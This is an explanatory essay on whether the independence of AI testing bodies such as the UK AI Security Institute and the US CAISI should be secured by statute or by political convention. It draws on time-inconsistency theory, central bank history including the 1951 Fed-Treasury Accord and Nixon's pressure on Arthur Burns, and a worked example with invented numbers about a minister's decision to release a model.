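# Should the independence of an AI oversight body be fixed in law or rest on political consensus?

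## What makes an oversight body independent, and which parts can a law fix?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test or supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An oversight body, whether or not it has legal powers, will eventually reach findings that ministers or companies would rather not hear. A legislature can protect the body in advance by writing its independence into law, or it can leave the body inside ordinary government and rely on custom and agreement among political parties to keep politicians out of its work.

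So far, no statute protects the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from political direction. Both test frontier models, often before release.

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and research safeguards. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

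CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it, also as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, the Commerce Department then told the centre to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older name.

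### Independence in law and in practice

In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". It also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. "Independent" can mean more than one thing, and the literature on public bodies distinguishes between these meanings.

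Legal independence is the protection from political direction that a statute, treaty or constitution gives a body. Actual independence is how far the body makes decisions without that direction in practice. A body can have one without the other. The head of a body with strong legal protection may still consult the minister before every difficult decision, and a body with no legal protection may work without interference for decades because nobody in office thinks interfering is worth the effort.

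Convention and political consensus can restrain politicians where the law does not. A convention is an unwritten rule that courts don't enforce but officials follow because breaking it would damage them politically. Political consensus is agreement among the parties that could form a government to leave a body alone. A consensus can form in a month, but a convention takes longer because people can only recognise it from occasions when a government wanted to interfere and held back. AISI has survived a change from a Conservative to a Labour government, which is decent evidence that both parties want it to exist. It is less clear that they would leave it alone when its findings hurt them, since three years is a short time in which to test this.

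### The parts of independence

A body can be free in one respect and dependent in another, so a drafter has to take the respects one at a time.

The appointment and dismissal of the head usually come first among the elements of independence. In Britain ministers control both. The Cabinet Office, the Prime Minister and the AI minister jointly announced Jade Leung's appointment as AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the United States the White House removed Collin Burns, the researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days into the job in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A statute can settle who appoints the head, for how long, with what qualifications and after what hearing. It can also impose for-cause removal, which allows the government to dismiss an official only for stated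 reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct, although the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026 bear on how far Congress may still use that device. It can limit how long an acting head may serve, which matters at CAISI because the acting director also leads the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, according to Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?*. No statute can secure a good appointment, because formal qualifications keep out the plainly unfit, but a government that wants a compliant head can nearly always find one with the right degrees.

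Control over funding affects independence more slowly. AISI's founders promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, but only if it could show that it still needed the money, which left room for a cut. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government instead announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026, but the same ministers could have announced a cut. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that. The CAISI figures differ mostly because Transformer includes a two-year federal loan, and both accounts imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

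A legislature can approve several years of funding for an oversight body at once, or let the body charge a levy on the companies it oversees. In the United States, however, a law that authorises spending does not provide the money. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI. When members of the House tried to get closer to that figure through a separate bill, a procedural rule limited them to the $20 million ceiling that the Appropriations Committee had set. AISI also needs computing power for its testing. Its founding plan gave it priority on publicly funded supercomputers, but ministers could reassign that priority without changing its budget.

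Who may give the body instructions is the part closest to the everyday meaning of independence. On 12 October 2026 CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A statute can forbid such instructions outright, or allow them only through an override clause, a provision that lets ministers overrule an independent body by a set, usually public, procedure. Both devices work on formal orders, but informal pressure, such as a telephone call or a remark about next year's budget, leaves nothing to publish and little for a court to review.

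An oversight body may also benefit from being close to the government. The Associated Press reports that some people following the CAISI move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer finds that AISI has more influence inside its government than CAISI does, and cites, among other things, Leung's second role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Nobody in the American government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and a statute that only moved the centre further from the White House would not create one. To provide both distance and influence, a law has to include a duty to respond to the body's findings as well as a ban on instructing it.

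People outside government learn what the testers found only if it is published. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter in which its directors had briefed him on growing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Straits Times, in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes the directors as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems. The public could read this advice because the Prime Minister agreed with it and wanted it published. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. CAISI still issued draft guidance for comment in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much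 a model adds to what a person could do unaided.

A statute can do a lot here by giving the body its own power to publish, setting deadlines, and having it report directly to the legislature. Any such law will need an exception for findings that would help an attacker, and a government that wanted to suppress a report would probably try to use that exception first. The law has less influence over what staff are willing to write down or say. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for people still working there. Whistleblower rules protect such people from dismissal but do much less to prevent a stalled career.

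The remaining part is access to the models, which an oversight body may have by legal right or only with developers' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. It also recounts how, in September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them; access returned after 17 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". CAISI's access also rests on agreements, including those described in Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

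A statute can replace voluntary access with a legal right by letting the oversight body demand models and documents and penalising companies that refuse. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not control what an American company does when the US government orders it not to give access. A company that complies grudgingly can also hand over a model without the help from its engineers that makes testing worthwhile.

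### Freedom over ends and freedom over means

Besides these protections, a body's independence depends on what it may decide. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose the objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach an objective that politicians have set. They favoured giving central banks instrument independence and leaving the goal to elected governments. A central bank with only instrument independence receives an inflation target from the government and sets interest rates as it sees fit.

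Politicians set the goals of both AISI and CAISI. British ministers wrote AISI's mission and left it to adjust its activities within that mission. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to SSTI. Both bodies have some freedom to choose their methods within those limits, but no statute guarantees it.

The distinction between setting goals and choosing means applies only partly to AI oversight. An inflation target is a number, and anyone can check afterwards whether the central bank hit it. No government has an equivalent number for tolerable risk from AI, and without one, choosing tests starts to become a way of choosing goals. An institute that spends its year testing whether models deceive their operators, and not whether they help with hacking, has judged that deception matters more. A statute that gave an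 AI body freedom over means would therefore have to define the goal closely enough for a court or a parliamentary committee to tell when ministers had interfered with the means, but loosely enough to cover dangers that nobody has yet listed.

### Independence from the companies

An oversight body can be independent of ministers and still depend on the firms it oversees. The choice between statute and political consensus mainly concerns independence from ministers, but each kind of dependence affects the other.

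The British founding paper anticipated secondments from AI companies, and the American centre, CAISI, serves as industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI also builds some of its tests with private partners, including a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the data company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These ties are not improper, and a small public body could hardly keep up without them, but they mean that the testers rely on companies. Private evaluators are even more vulnerable, because developers can limit their access or drop them, as the Associated Press observes.

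Measures that make an oversight body less dependent on government can make it more dependent on industry, and vice versa. A levy on developers frees the body from the annual budget round but ties its income to the industry's fortunes. A ban on recruiting from AI companies would reduce their influence, but it would also shrink the small pool of experts and give a government a respectable reason to reject candidates it disliked. Burns had worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. A legal right of access does not make the body more dependent on companies, but if ministers can instruct the body, they can use that right too.

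### How hard each foundation is to undo

Governments can place any of these protections on stronger or weaker ground. The table runs from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Foundation | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial announcement | The minister or a successor, by another announcement | The policy paper that founded AISI |
| Executive order | The president or a successor, by a new order | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
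| Ordinary statute | A majority in the legislature, and in the United States normally the president as well | The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write CAISI's role into law |
| Treaty or constitution | All the states that signed, or a special majority | The EU treaties, which forbid governments to seek to influence the European Central Bank |

The top two rows differ little. An order is more formal than an announcement and binds the departments below the president, but one person can still cancel it. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden order. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An order also cannot change a law Congress has enacted. When Trump told agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial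 intelligence", CAISI had a new name within about two weeks, but the legal definition of artificial intelligence did not change. Only Congress can change that definition, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

The large step is from the executive's own acts to a statute, because a statute adds veto players (people, parties or chambers whose agreement is needed to change the law). The size of that step depends on the country. An American repeal has to pass two chambers and normally needs the president's signature, whereas a British government with a firm majority in the Commons can usually repeal an act if it is willing to give the repeal parliamentary time. Treaties, in the bottom row, also vary in durability, depending on the rules for amending and leaving them. The EU treaties are hard to amend because every member state must ratify the change, but American presidents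 have withdrawn from other treaties without asking Congress.

A law can also make an oversight body harder to abolish without protecting it from political control. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature sets its existence, duties or powers, but that act may still let the minister instruct the body and dismiss its head. Transformer argues that codifying CAISI's role would help to insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The second claim is stronger than the first. As Transformer describes it, the AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's present work on a statutory footing and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Staff ordered to stop testing could then point to a duty that Congress had given them, but they would still answer to the Commerce Secretary.

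## Why would a government tie its own hands, and can a statute tie them?

Legal independence takes away a minister's power to give orders to an oversight body. Losing that power can be useful, even though she could choose to leave the body alone when its judgement is good. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that merely having discretion can do harm, because other people know about it and plan accordingly.

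One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees, even at considerable cost. It can announce that it will never do so, but people can predict that it will once families live beside the river. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building there would have prevented the need for the levees by keeping the houses from being built.

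Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A promise that is best to make in advance is no longer best to keep when the time comes. The problem arises even when, as Kydland and Prescott assume, the policymaker shares the public's aims and takes the whole future into account. By the time she decides, people have already acted on their guess about her decision, so she treats what they did as fixed. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice in every period, given what has already happened and that the government will keep choosing in the same way. Such a policy ignores how expected future decisions affect behaviour today. It produces the best overall result only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to anything the government cares about.

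The best-known application is inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment depends on the gap between the inflation that people expect and the inflation that they get:

u = u₀ + λ(e − x)

Here u is unemployment, u₀ is its normal rate, e is expected inflation, x is actual inflation, and λ is a positive number that measures how strongly unemployment responds to unexpected inflation. Suppose u₀ is 5% and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation and the central bank produces 4%, unemployment falls to 3%, which a government that cares about jobs will find attractive. Workers and firms can see this coming, so they build 4% into wages and prices. Inflation of 4% then leaves unemployment at 5%, and a sudden return to zero inflation would push it up to 7%. If the central bank had been unable to inflate, unemployment would still have been 5% and prices would have been stable.

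Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for instance, that economic rules passed by Congress might take effect only after two years. They also explained why a powerful majority might want to limit itself. Workers who control a government could gain from a constitution that stops them seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more when they expect to keep their savings, and the extra capital raises wages. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, described discretion as a type of rule that guarantees nothing about the government's future behaviour.

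The problem extends beyond inflation. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's work mentions tax rates, and *Time Consistency*, from Money and Banking, adds prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound. Banks lend more recklessly if they expect a rescue, and a government that has promised never to rescue them may still do so when one is about to fail. AI developers could similarly expect a government that wants their models on the market to go back on its promise to regulate them strictly.

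### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a minister must approve every frontier model before its release. No British or American minister has this power today, and the numbers below are invented. A release is worth 4 to the minister, and a serious accident subtracts 15. The chance of an accident is 2% if the developer was careful and 20% if it was careless. Care costs the developer money, and the developer wants its model released. If the minister refuses, she gets 0.

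| Minister's expected result | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release, with a gain of 4 | 4 − 0.3 = 3.7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Release, with a gain of 10 | 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The minister would like to announce that she will refuse carelessly built models. But once a developer submits one, she gets 1 from releasing it and 0 from refusing it, so she releases it. Developers foresee this and don't spend money on care. If refusal were certain, they would be careful and she would get 3.7. She would therefore gain 2.7 from being unable to release carelessly built models.

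Her promise holds only if she would lose more than 1 by breaking it. If the gain from a release rises to 10, that loss must exceed 7, but the benefit to her of a believable promise stays at 2.7 (9.7 − 7). A protection that works for years on ordinary models can therefore fail on the first model expected to bring enormous economic or military gains, which may also be the one that most needs testing.

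The result also depends on how much of the harm the minister counts. If she counted the harm from an accident as more than 20, she would refuse careless models without having promised anything, because a 20% chance of that harm would outweigh the gain of 4. If she expects to leave office before half of such accidents happen, she may count the harm as only 7.5. Releasing the careless model then gives her a net gain of 2.5, and it would take a stronger penalty to make her keep her promise.

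One way to create the penalty is to give the decision on releases to an oversight body whose head gains nothing from them. The minister then has to overrule the body, dismiss its head or change the law before a carelessly built model can be released. If the body only tests models, the minister may instead be tempted to bury an awkward finding, but developers can foresee that too. Either arrangement works only if the testers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise, a developer gains little from being careful, however firm the minister is.

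### What it costs to break a statute or a convention

As the example shows, both approaches can be measured by how much a politician would lose by breaking the commitment. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, calls this loss an audience cost. Governments can abolish the central banks they create, so a central bank's independence depends on people who will notice and punish an attack on it. Voters can remove the government, and investors can move their money abroad.

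Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who exchange vows in front of a priest and their relatives. The man and woman at dinner can later disagree about whether he promised anything, but the couple can't, because their vows were explicit and their relatives heard them. Similarly, a minister who promised in a speech to respect an institute can say that reporters misquoted her, but a minister who dismisses the institute's head for disobeying an order can't claim it was a misunderstanding.

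A statute makes it harder for a government to break its commitment to the body's independence. To repeal it, the minister needs a majority, has to give up parliamentary time that she wanted for something else, and must defend the change in public. A majority is hardest to assemble where the veto players disagree with one another, a claim that researchers have tested statistically on central banks. A British government with a firm majority mainly faces lost time and embarrassment, while an American president may not find the votes at all.

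A politician will look for the easiest way round a protection, which is seldom repeal. If a statute protects the head of an institute from dismissal but leaves the budget with the minister, the commitment is only as hard to break as the budget is to cut. Making the statute harder to repeal does not protect the institute from such a cut.

The penalty for breaking a convention is mostly lost reputation and the other parties' reaction. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that reputation can partly replace a formal rule when a policymaker deals with the same people repeatedly. In their example, inflation settles between the ideal rate and the rate under full discretion, and it is closer to the discretionary rate when the policymaker gives less weight to the future.

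The release example can show why. Suppose that after one careless release, developers expect more of them and stop taking care. The minister then gets 1 instead of 3.7 from every later release, a loss of 2.7 each time. Suppose also that she cares about later decisions as much as the present one. If breaking her promise gains her 1, expecting a single later decision is enough to deter her. If breaking it gains her 7, she must expect at least three later decisions, on which she would lose 8.1 in total. A minister who will leave office next month expects none, so her reputation with developers no longer restrains her.

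Now suppose that she would lose 5 whenever she evaded or repealed a statute. The statute would stop her from breaking her promise for a gain of 1, even in her last month in office. It would not stop her for a gain of 7, though concern for her reputation alone would if she had three decisions ahead of her. A statute therefore restrains politicians who expect to leave soon better than a convention does, though a convention can be the stronger restraint on those who expect to stay. The losses can also add up, because a minister who repeals a protective law may damage her reputation too.

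Parties last longer than ministers, so a convention has more force than a minister's own career would suggest. Lohmann points out that parties expecting to alternate in power can all gain by giving up partisan control of monetary policy. Similarly, a governing party that dismisses the head of an AI institute over an unwelcome finding must expect its rival to do the same after the next election. The fear of retaliation is strongest when both parties value the institute and agree on what counts as interference. If a party's supporters regard the institute as an obstacle, breaking the convention may even win it votes.

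A convention also needs an audience that can recognise a breach. Lohmann distinguishes ordinary voters, who can punish a breach most heavily but follow few details, from specialists, who follow the details but have few votes. The specialists' advantage is that they can forgive a breach. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its announced money supply targets, but its reputation survived because expert observers understood its explanations.

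Most people who follow AI testing are specialists. Researchers and foreign partner institutes would probably notice if AISI stopped testing for a particular danger, but they can't vote out a British government. Central banks also have investors watching them, who can react within hours to the dismissal of a governor. Nothing comparable happens when a minister asks an AI institute to soften a report. This weakens the case for relying on convention alone, at least until a larger group depends on the institute's findings. It also somewhat weakens the case for a statute, because part of a statute's force comes from the publicity a breach attracts.

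### Does delegation only move the problem?

All this assumes that a government can make a statute hard enough to break. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, the economist Bennett McCallum (1995) objected that a contract between a government and its central bank merely relocates the motive to break promises. People who don't believe a government's promise about inflation have little reason to believe its promise to leave the central bank alone. Similarly, a legislature that gives an AI institute control over model releases can take that control back when a lucrative but carelessly built model comes along.

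Legislatures sometimes abolish bodies they created. Congress established the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by statute, but it stopped being a separate agency in 1999, when its functions moved into the State Department, as David Lewis notes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*.

McCallum also argued that a central bank can resist the temptation to inflate even when nothing binds it, and still respond to booms and slumps. This supports the case for relying on consensus. A minister who understood the release example could refuse every careless model, and in time developers would believe her. Some ministers might manage this, but developers also have to guess how a minister's successor will act. McCallum's argument helps little with that guess because it shows only that restraint is possible.

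The economist Grischa Perino tested the relocation objection with a model in *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (2008). In the model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project, but would rather keep the money once the firm has finished. The government can write the promise into law at a cost, and undoing the law later costs the same amount. The firm believes the promise only if paying would cost the government no more than undoing the law. Perino then lets the government use the same legal tools to appoint an official who decides the payment.

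If everyone knows the right payment from the start, McCallum is correct and the official adds nothing. But the official helps when the project's value is uncertain, because he can pay less for a project of little value without casting doubt on the government's good faith. This flexibility makes the arrangement more useful to the government, which therefore spends more on making it hard to undo.

AI oversight is a case of uncertainty. If Parliament could specify today which future releases will be careless, it could ban them directly and would not need an independent institute to judge them. But Perino's result holds only if the official does not share the government's temptation and responds at least somewhat to new information. If a minister appoints an official who favours quick releases, the institute will allow them, even if the law protecting that official is very hard to repeal.

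*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) had already offered a different reply, which accepts that politicians can always undo what they have done. In its model, a policymaker appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does, but keeps the option of dismissing the banker at some loss. In ordinary times, the policymaker would lose more than they gained from a dismissal, so the banker keeps to their own policy. After an extreme shock, the banker gives way just enough to avoid dismissal. The protection is deliberately partial because nobody can foresee every emergency in which a fixed policy would do great damage.

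In the release example, suppose the minister loses 3 by overruling the institute. The institute can then refuse a careless model worth a net 1 to her. But if the model is worth a net 7, she would gain 4 by overruling the institute, and its head knows it. To keep his position, he has to offer terms worth at least 4 to her, perhaps a release to a limited set of customers. The minister never overrules him, so the institute looks fully independent to the public.

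Actual independence is hard to measure. A long period without dismissals or overrides could mean that ministers respect the institute, or that the institute has learned what they will tolerate. The second possibility gives drafters a reason to make overrides difficult and visible, but not impossible. Several central bank laws contain such clauses.

Lohmann's reply answers McCallum only if a government really suffers consequences for breaking the law, and the law can't create those consequences just by declaring them. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why powerful people obey written limits at all. Thomas Hobbes argued as early as 1651 that a ruler who can repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him, and James Madison feared that rights on paper would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. A review in Jotwell, an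 online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates Levinson's question with the examples that American presidents do not extend their own terms and Congress does not abolish the Supreme Court, though it isn't obvious what stops them.

Levinson finds the usual answer, courts, incomplete because it doesn't explain why a president who commands an army would obey a judge who doesn't. He starts from Madison's solution, which was to give power to people whose interests would lead them to defend the arrangement. This works only if those people continue to want what the rule protects and their own position is hard to remove. Levinson points out that Madison never explained why their position would be hard to remove, and that most modern social scientists haven't either. He then collects mechanisms from social science by which arrangements become entrenched, and argues that they protect structures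 of decision-making better than they protect particular policies.

The Bundesbank, as Lohmann describes it, fits this account well. Germany's regional governments appointed most of its governing council and guarded that right closely. They also controlled the parliament's second chamber, which had to consent to changes in the bank's law. They paid little attention to inflation but defended the bank to protect their power of appointment. The federal government still got most of the changes it sought in 1957 and 1992, after delay and some political damage.

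This suggests that a clause forbidding ministers to interfere with an AI body would be weak on its own. Giving a parliamentary committee a share in appointing the head would create a group of politicians who would lose influence if the body lost its independence. A duty to report to the legislature could also give politicians a reason to defend the body, if members came to value the reports. A country that copied the Bundesbank's law but had no strong regional governments would lack the Bundesbank's defenders, and Lohmann warns that institutions work less well when copied to other countries for this reason.

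The law professor Josh Chafetz, replying to Levinson, thinks that accounts of this kind leave out political morality. Some officials, he says, keep to a constitution because they believe they ought to, even when it harms their own interests. If he is right, conventions can hold even when officials would gain by breaking them. But it would be unwise to design an institution that relies on this sense of obligation, because the law is needed mainly to restrain officials who lack it.

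### Politicians who expect to lose power

Time inconsistency explains why a government might want to restrain itself. In his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, the political scientist Terry Moe described politicians whose main worry is the next government. A party that builds an agency knows that its opponents may later run it. The party can protect the agency with detailed mandates and procedures that are hard to change, though these also limit its own control while it is in office.

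Opponents also help design the agency, and they may want it to work badly. A summary of Moe's chapter, published on adambrown.info, quotes him calling the structure of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission "a means of political attack and defense". It also says that the labour movement imposed awkward procedures on OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, from the start because the movement was unsure who would hold power later. On this account, political rivals use legal protection against each other, and an agency with a great deal of it may be worse at its job.

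By Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, a government that wants developers to take care during its own term should bind itself early. By Moe's, a government that wants to restrain its successor can keep control until the polls turn against it, then legislate. A law protecting an AI body that passed in a government's last year in office would therefore suggest that the government wanted to restrain its successor.

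His account also implies that an AI body is most likely to get legal protection when one party values it much more than the other and expects to lose. If both parties value it about equally, neither has much to fear from the other, and neither will spend parliamentary time on a statute. AISI fits this so far, since both main parties have kept it without protecting it by law. Political consensus may remove the motive for a law when one would be easiest to pass. A party that expects to win nearly every election has no reason to protect the body from its own ministers, and only its weaker rival would want to.

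After its opponents promised to revoke its order on AI, the Biden administration had good reason to want the new American institute in statute. A law would have needed Republican votes, however, because the party had controlled the House of Representatives since January 2023. A British government that expects defeat can usually still legislate until the election, but its successor can repeal the act just as easily.

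When a protective law needs votes from both sides, Moe's account is a reason to read the compromises closely. A party that dislikes AI oversight but can't block a bill may accept a secure term for the body's head in exchange for a narrow mandate or a low spending ceiling. The head would then be hard to dismiss, but the body could do little important work.

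## How did central banks gain independence before any law granted it?

Central bankers in Canada, Australia and Britain took control of interest rates before any law gave it to them. Politicians agreed to the change in a press statement, a letter or an exchange of promises, and legislatures wrote it into law later or not at all. The United States is a partial exception, because Congress had protected the Federal Reserve (the Fed) by statute long before the Fed made much use of that protection.

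### The United States: a protected bank that took orders

The Banking Act of 1935 made the Fed more independent of the executive, as Richardson, Komai and Gou explain in *Banking Act of 1935*. It removed the Treasury Secretary from the Fed's board and gave governors staggered fourteen-year terms. A president could remove a governor only "for cause", a protection President Trump challenged when he tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook. According to Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?*, Congress had considered letting the president dismiss governors at will but rejected the idea.

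The Act left some important matters unaddressed. Allan Sproul noted in *The "Accord"* (1964) that Congress had given the Fed no clear mandate to keep prices stable. Sproul was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the events he described. He also wrote that the Fed's and the Treasury's responsibilities overlapped, since the Treasury wanted to borrow cheaply and the Fed's decisions affected its borrowing costs. The chairman had less protection than the other governors, because a president could decline to reappoint him as chairman. President Truman did this to Marriner Eccles in 1948, though Eccles kept his seat on the board.

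In April 1942 the Fed agreed, at the Treasury's request, to hold the interest rate on short-term government debt at 3/8 of 1%, and it also kept the rate on long-term bonds below 2.5%. Romero's *The Treasury-Fed Accord* explains that whenever investors did not want government debt at such low rates, the Fed bought it with newly created money, so it could no longer control how much money was in circulation. No law obliged the Fed to do this, but its officials thought that winning the war mattered more than keeping that control.

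The arrangement outlived the war by more than five years, during which the Fed had very little actual independence despite its strong legal independence. Consumer prices rose by 17.6% between June 1946 and June 1947, but Truman and his Treasury Secretary, John Snyder, wanted to protect the value of war bonds. The Fed asked the Treasury's permission for even small changes. Sproul recalled that the Fed spent all of 1946 pressing to raise one short-term rate, and the Treasury did not agree until July 1947.

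The Korean War raised inflation again, and on 18 August 1950 the Fed raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, from 1.5% to 1.75%. It told the Treasury after deciding. Within an hour the Treasury announced that it would refinance $13.5 billion of debt at the old, lower rate. Few investors accepted the offer, so the Fed had to buy more than 80% of the maturing debt to spare the Treasury an embarrassing failure.

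On 31 January 1951 Truman called the Fed's whole rate-setting committee to the White House. The next day he released a letter thanking the chairman, Thomas McCabe, for an assurance that the Fed would keep supporting the bond market. The Fed's record of the meeting contained no such assurance. That weekend Eccles gave the record to the newspapers without consulting his colleagues. Soon afterwards the Fed told the Treasury that it would stop supporting existing rates on 19 February.

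Members of Congress then helped settle the dispute. Senate leaders told both sides to reach an agreement, and on 22 February Senator Paul Douglas, a member of Truman's own party, urged the Treasury in a speech to back down. The economic historian Robert Hetzel thinks the Treasury settled because it knew Congress would no longer support it (quoted in Marketplace, *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy*, 2022). On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced in a single sentence that they had "reached full accord".

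The longer, private agreement was more cautious. As Sproul summarised it, the Fed would support certain long-term bonds for only a short while. It would also leave its discount rate alone for the rest of 1951 unless circumstances were compelling, and each side would consult the other before changing policy. According to Brookings, the link was not fully cut until 1953. McCabe resigned at the end of March, which let Truman choose the next chairman. The St. Louis Fed's *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951* records that McCabe's successor was William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated for the Treasury.

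Scholars disagree about whether the Accord created the Fed's independence. Gary Richardson and David Wilcox, whom Brookings cites, trace it to the 1935 Act. They point out that if the Fed's independence rested on an agreement with the Treasury, any president could order the Treasury to undo it, whereas undoing a statute takes Congress or the Supreme Court. The question matters again because the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, has called for another accord with the Treasury. Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, has warned that a bad version could let the Treasury use the Fed's holdings to bypass Congress.

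The 1935 Act helps explain why Eccles could contradict a president in public. Truman had already taken the chairmanship from him but could not easily dismiss him from the board for disagreeing. The Act reduced the personal risk of defying the president, but it can't alone explain the change of 1951, since its protections were in force throughout the nine years of low rates. The Fed also needed officials willing to take that risk and members of Congress who would support them.

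### Nixon and Arthur Burns

Twenty years later, a chairman with the same statutory protection did not defy the president. Richard Nixon appointed Arthur Burns, a distinguished economist and a political ally, to lead the Fed from February 1970. Nixon believed a weak economy had cost him the 1960 election, and he did not want unemployment to be rising when he ran for reelection in 1972.

*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes Nixon's secret recordings of his conversations about monetary policy. In October 1971 Nixon complained that money was too tight, and Burns replied that banks already had plenty to lend. On 10 December Burns telephoned to say he had cut the discount rate, partly to warn his own committee that he wanted "more aggressive steps". Nixon encouraged him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". In February 1972 Nixon told Burns that he didn't really care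 what the Fed did in April, presumably because a change that late would not affect the economy before the November election.

Nixon could put pressure on Burns without threatening to dismiss him, and a rule allowing removal only for cause does not prevent such pressure. On 24 December his budget director, George Shultz, told Nixon that it had been useful to discuss appointments to the Fed's board with Burns, so that Burns would see he did not have "complete control". William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later described a campaign of anonymous leaks. The leakers floated a plan to enlarge the board so that Nixon could appoint a majority. They also falsely claimed that Burns wanted a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut.

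It is less certain that the pressure changed what Burns did. He had favoured wage and price controls since May 1970, when Nixon and his advisers still opposed them. Once the controls were in place, he may honestly have believed they would contain inflation while cheaper money reduced unemployment. Abrams thinks the question may never be settled. Burns's colleagues did find his policy too loose. Of the 22 dissenting votes on the rate-setting committee between his appointment and the election, 20 favoured tighter policy, according to Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissenting votes favoured easier policy. Inflation, which the controls had held to 3.6% in 1972, reached 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974.

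Protection against dismissal helps only officials who want to resist pressure, and an ally may give in without much. In March 1971 Burns told Nixon that he had come to Washington partly because "I wanted to work with you and to help you", according to the transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971*.

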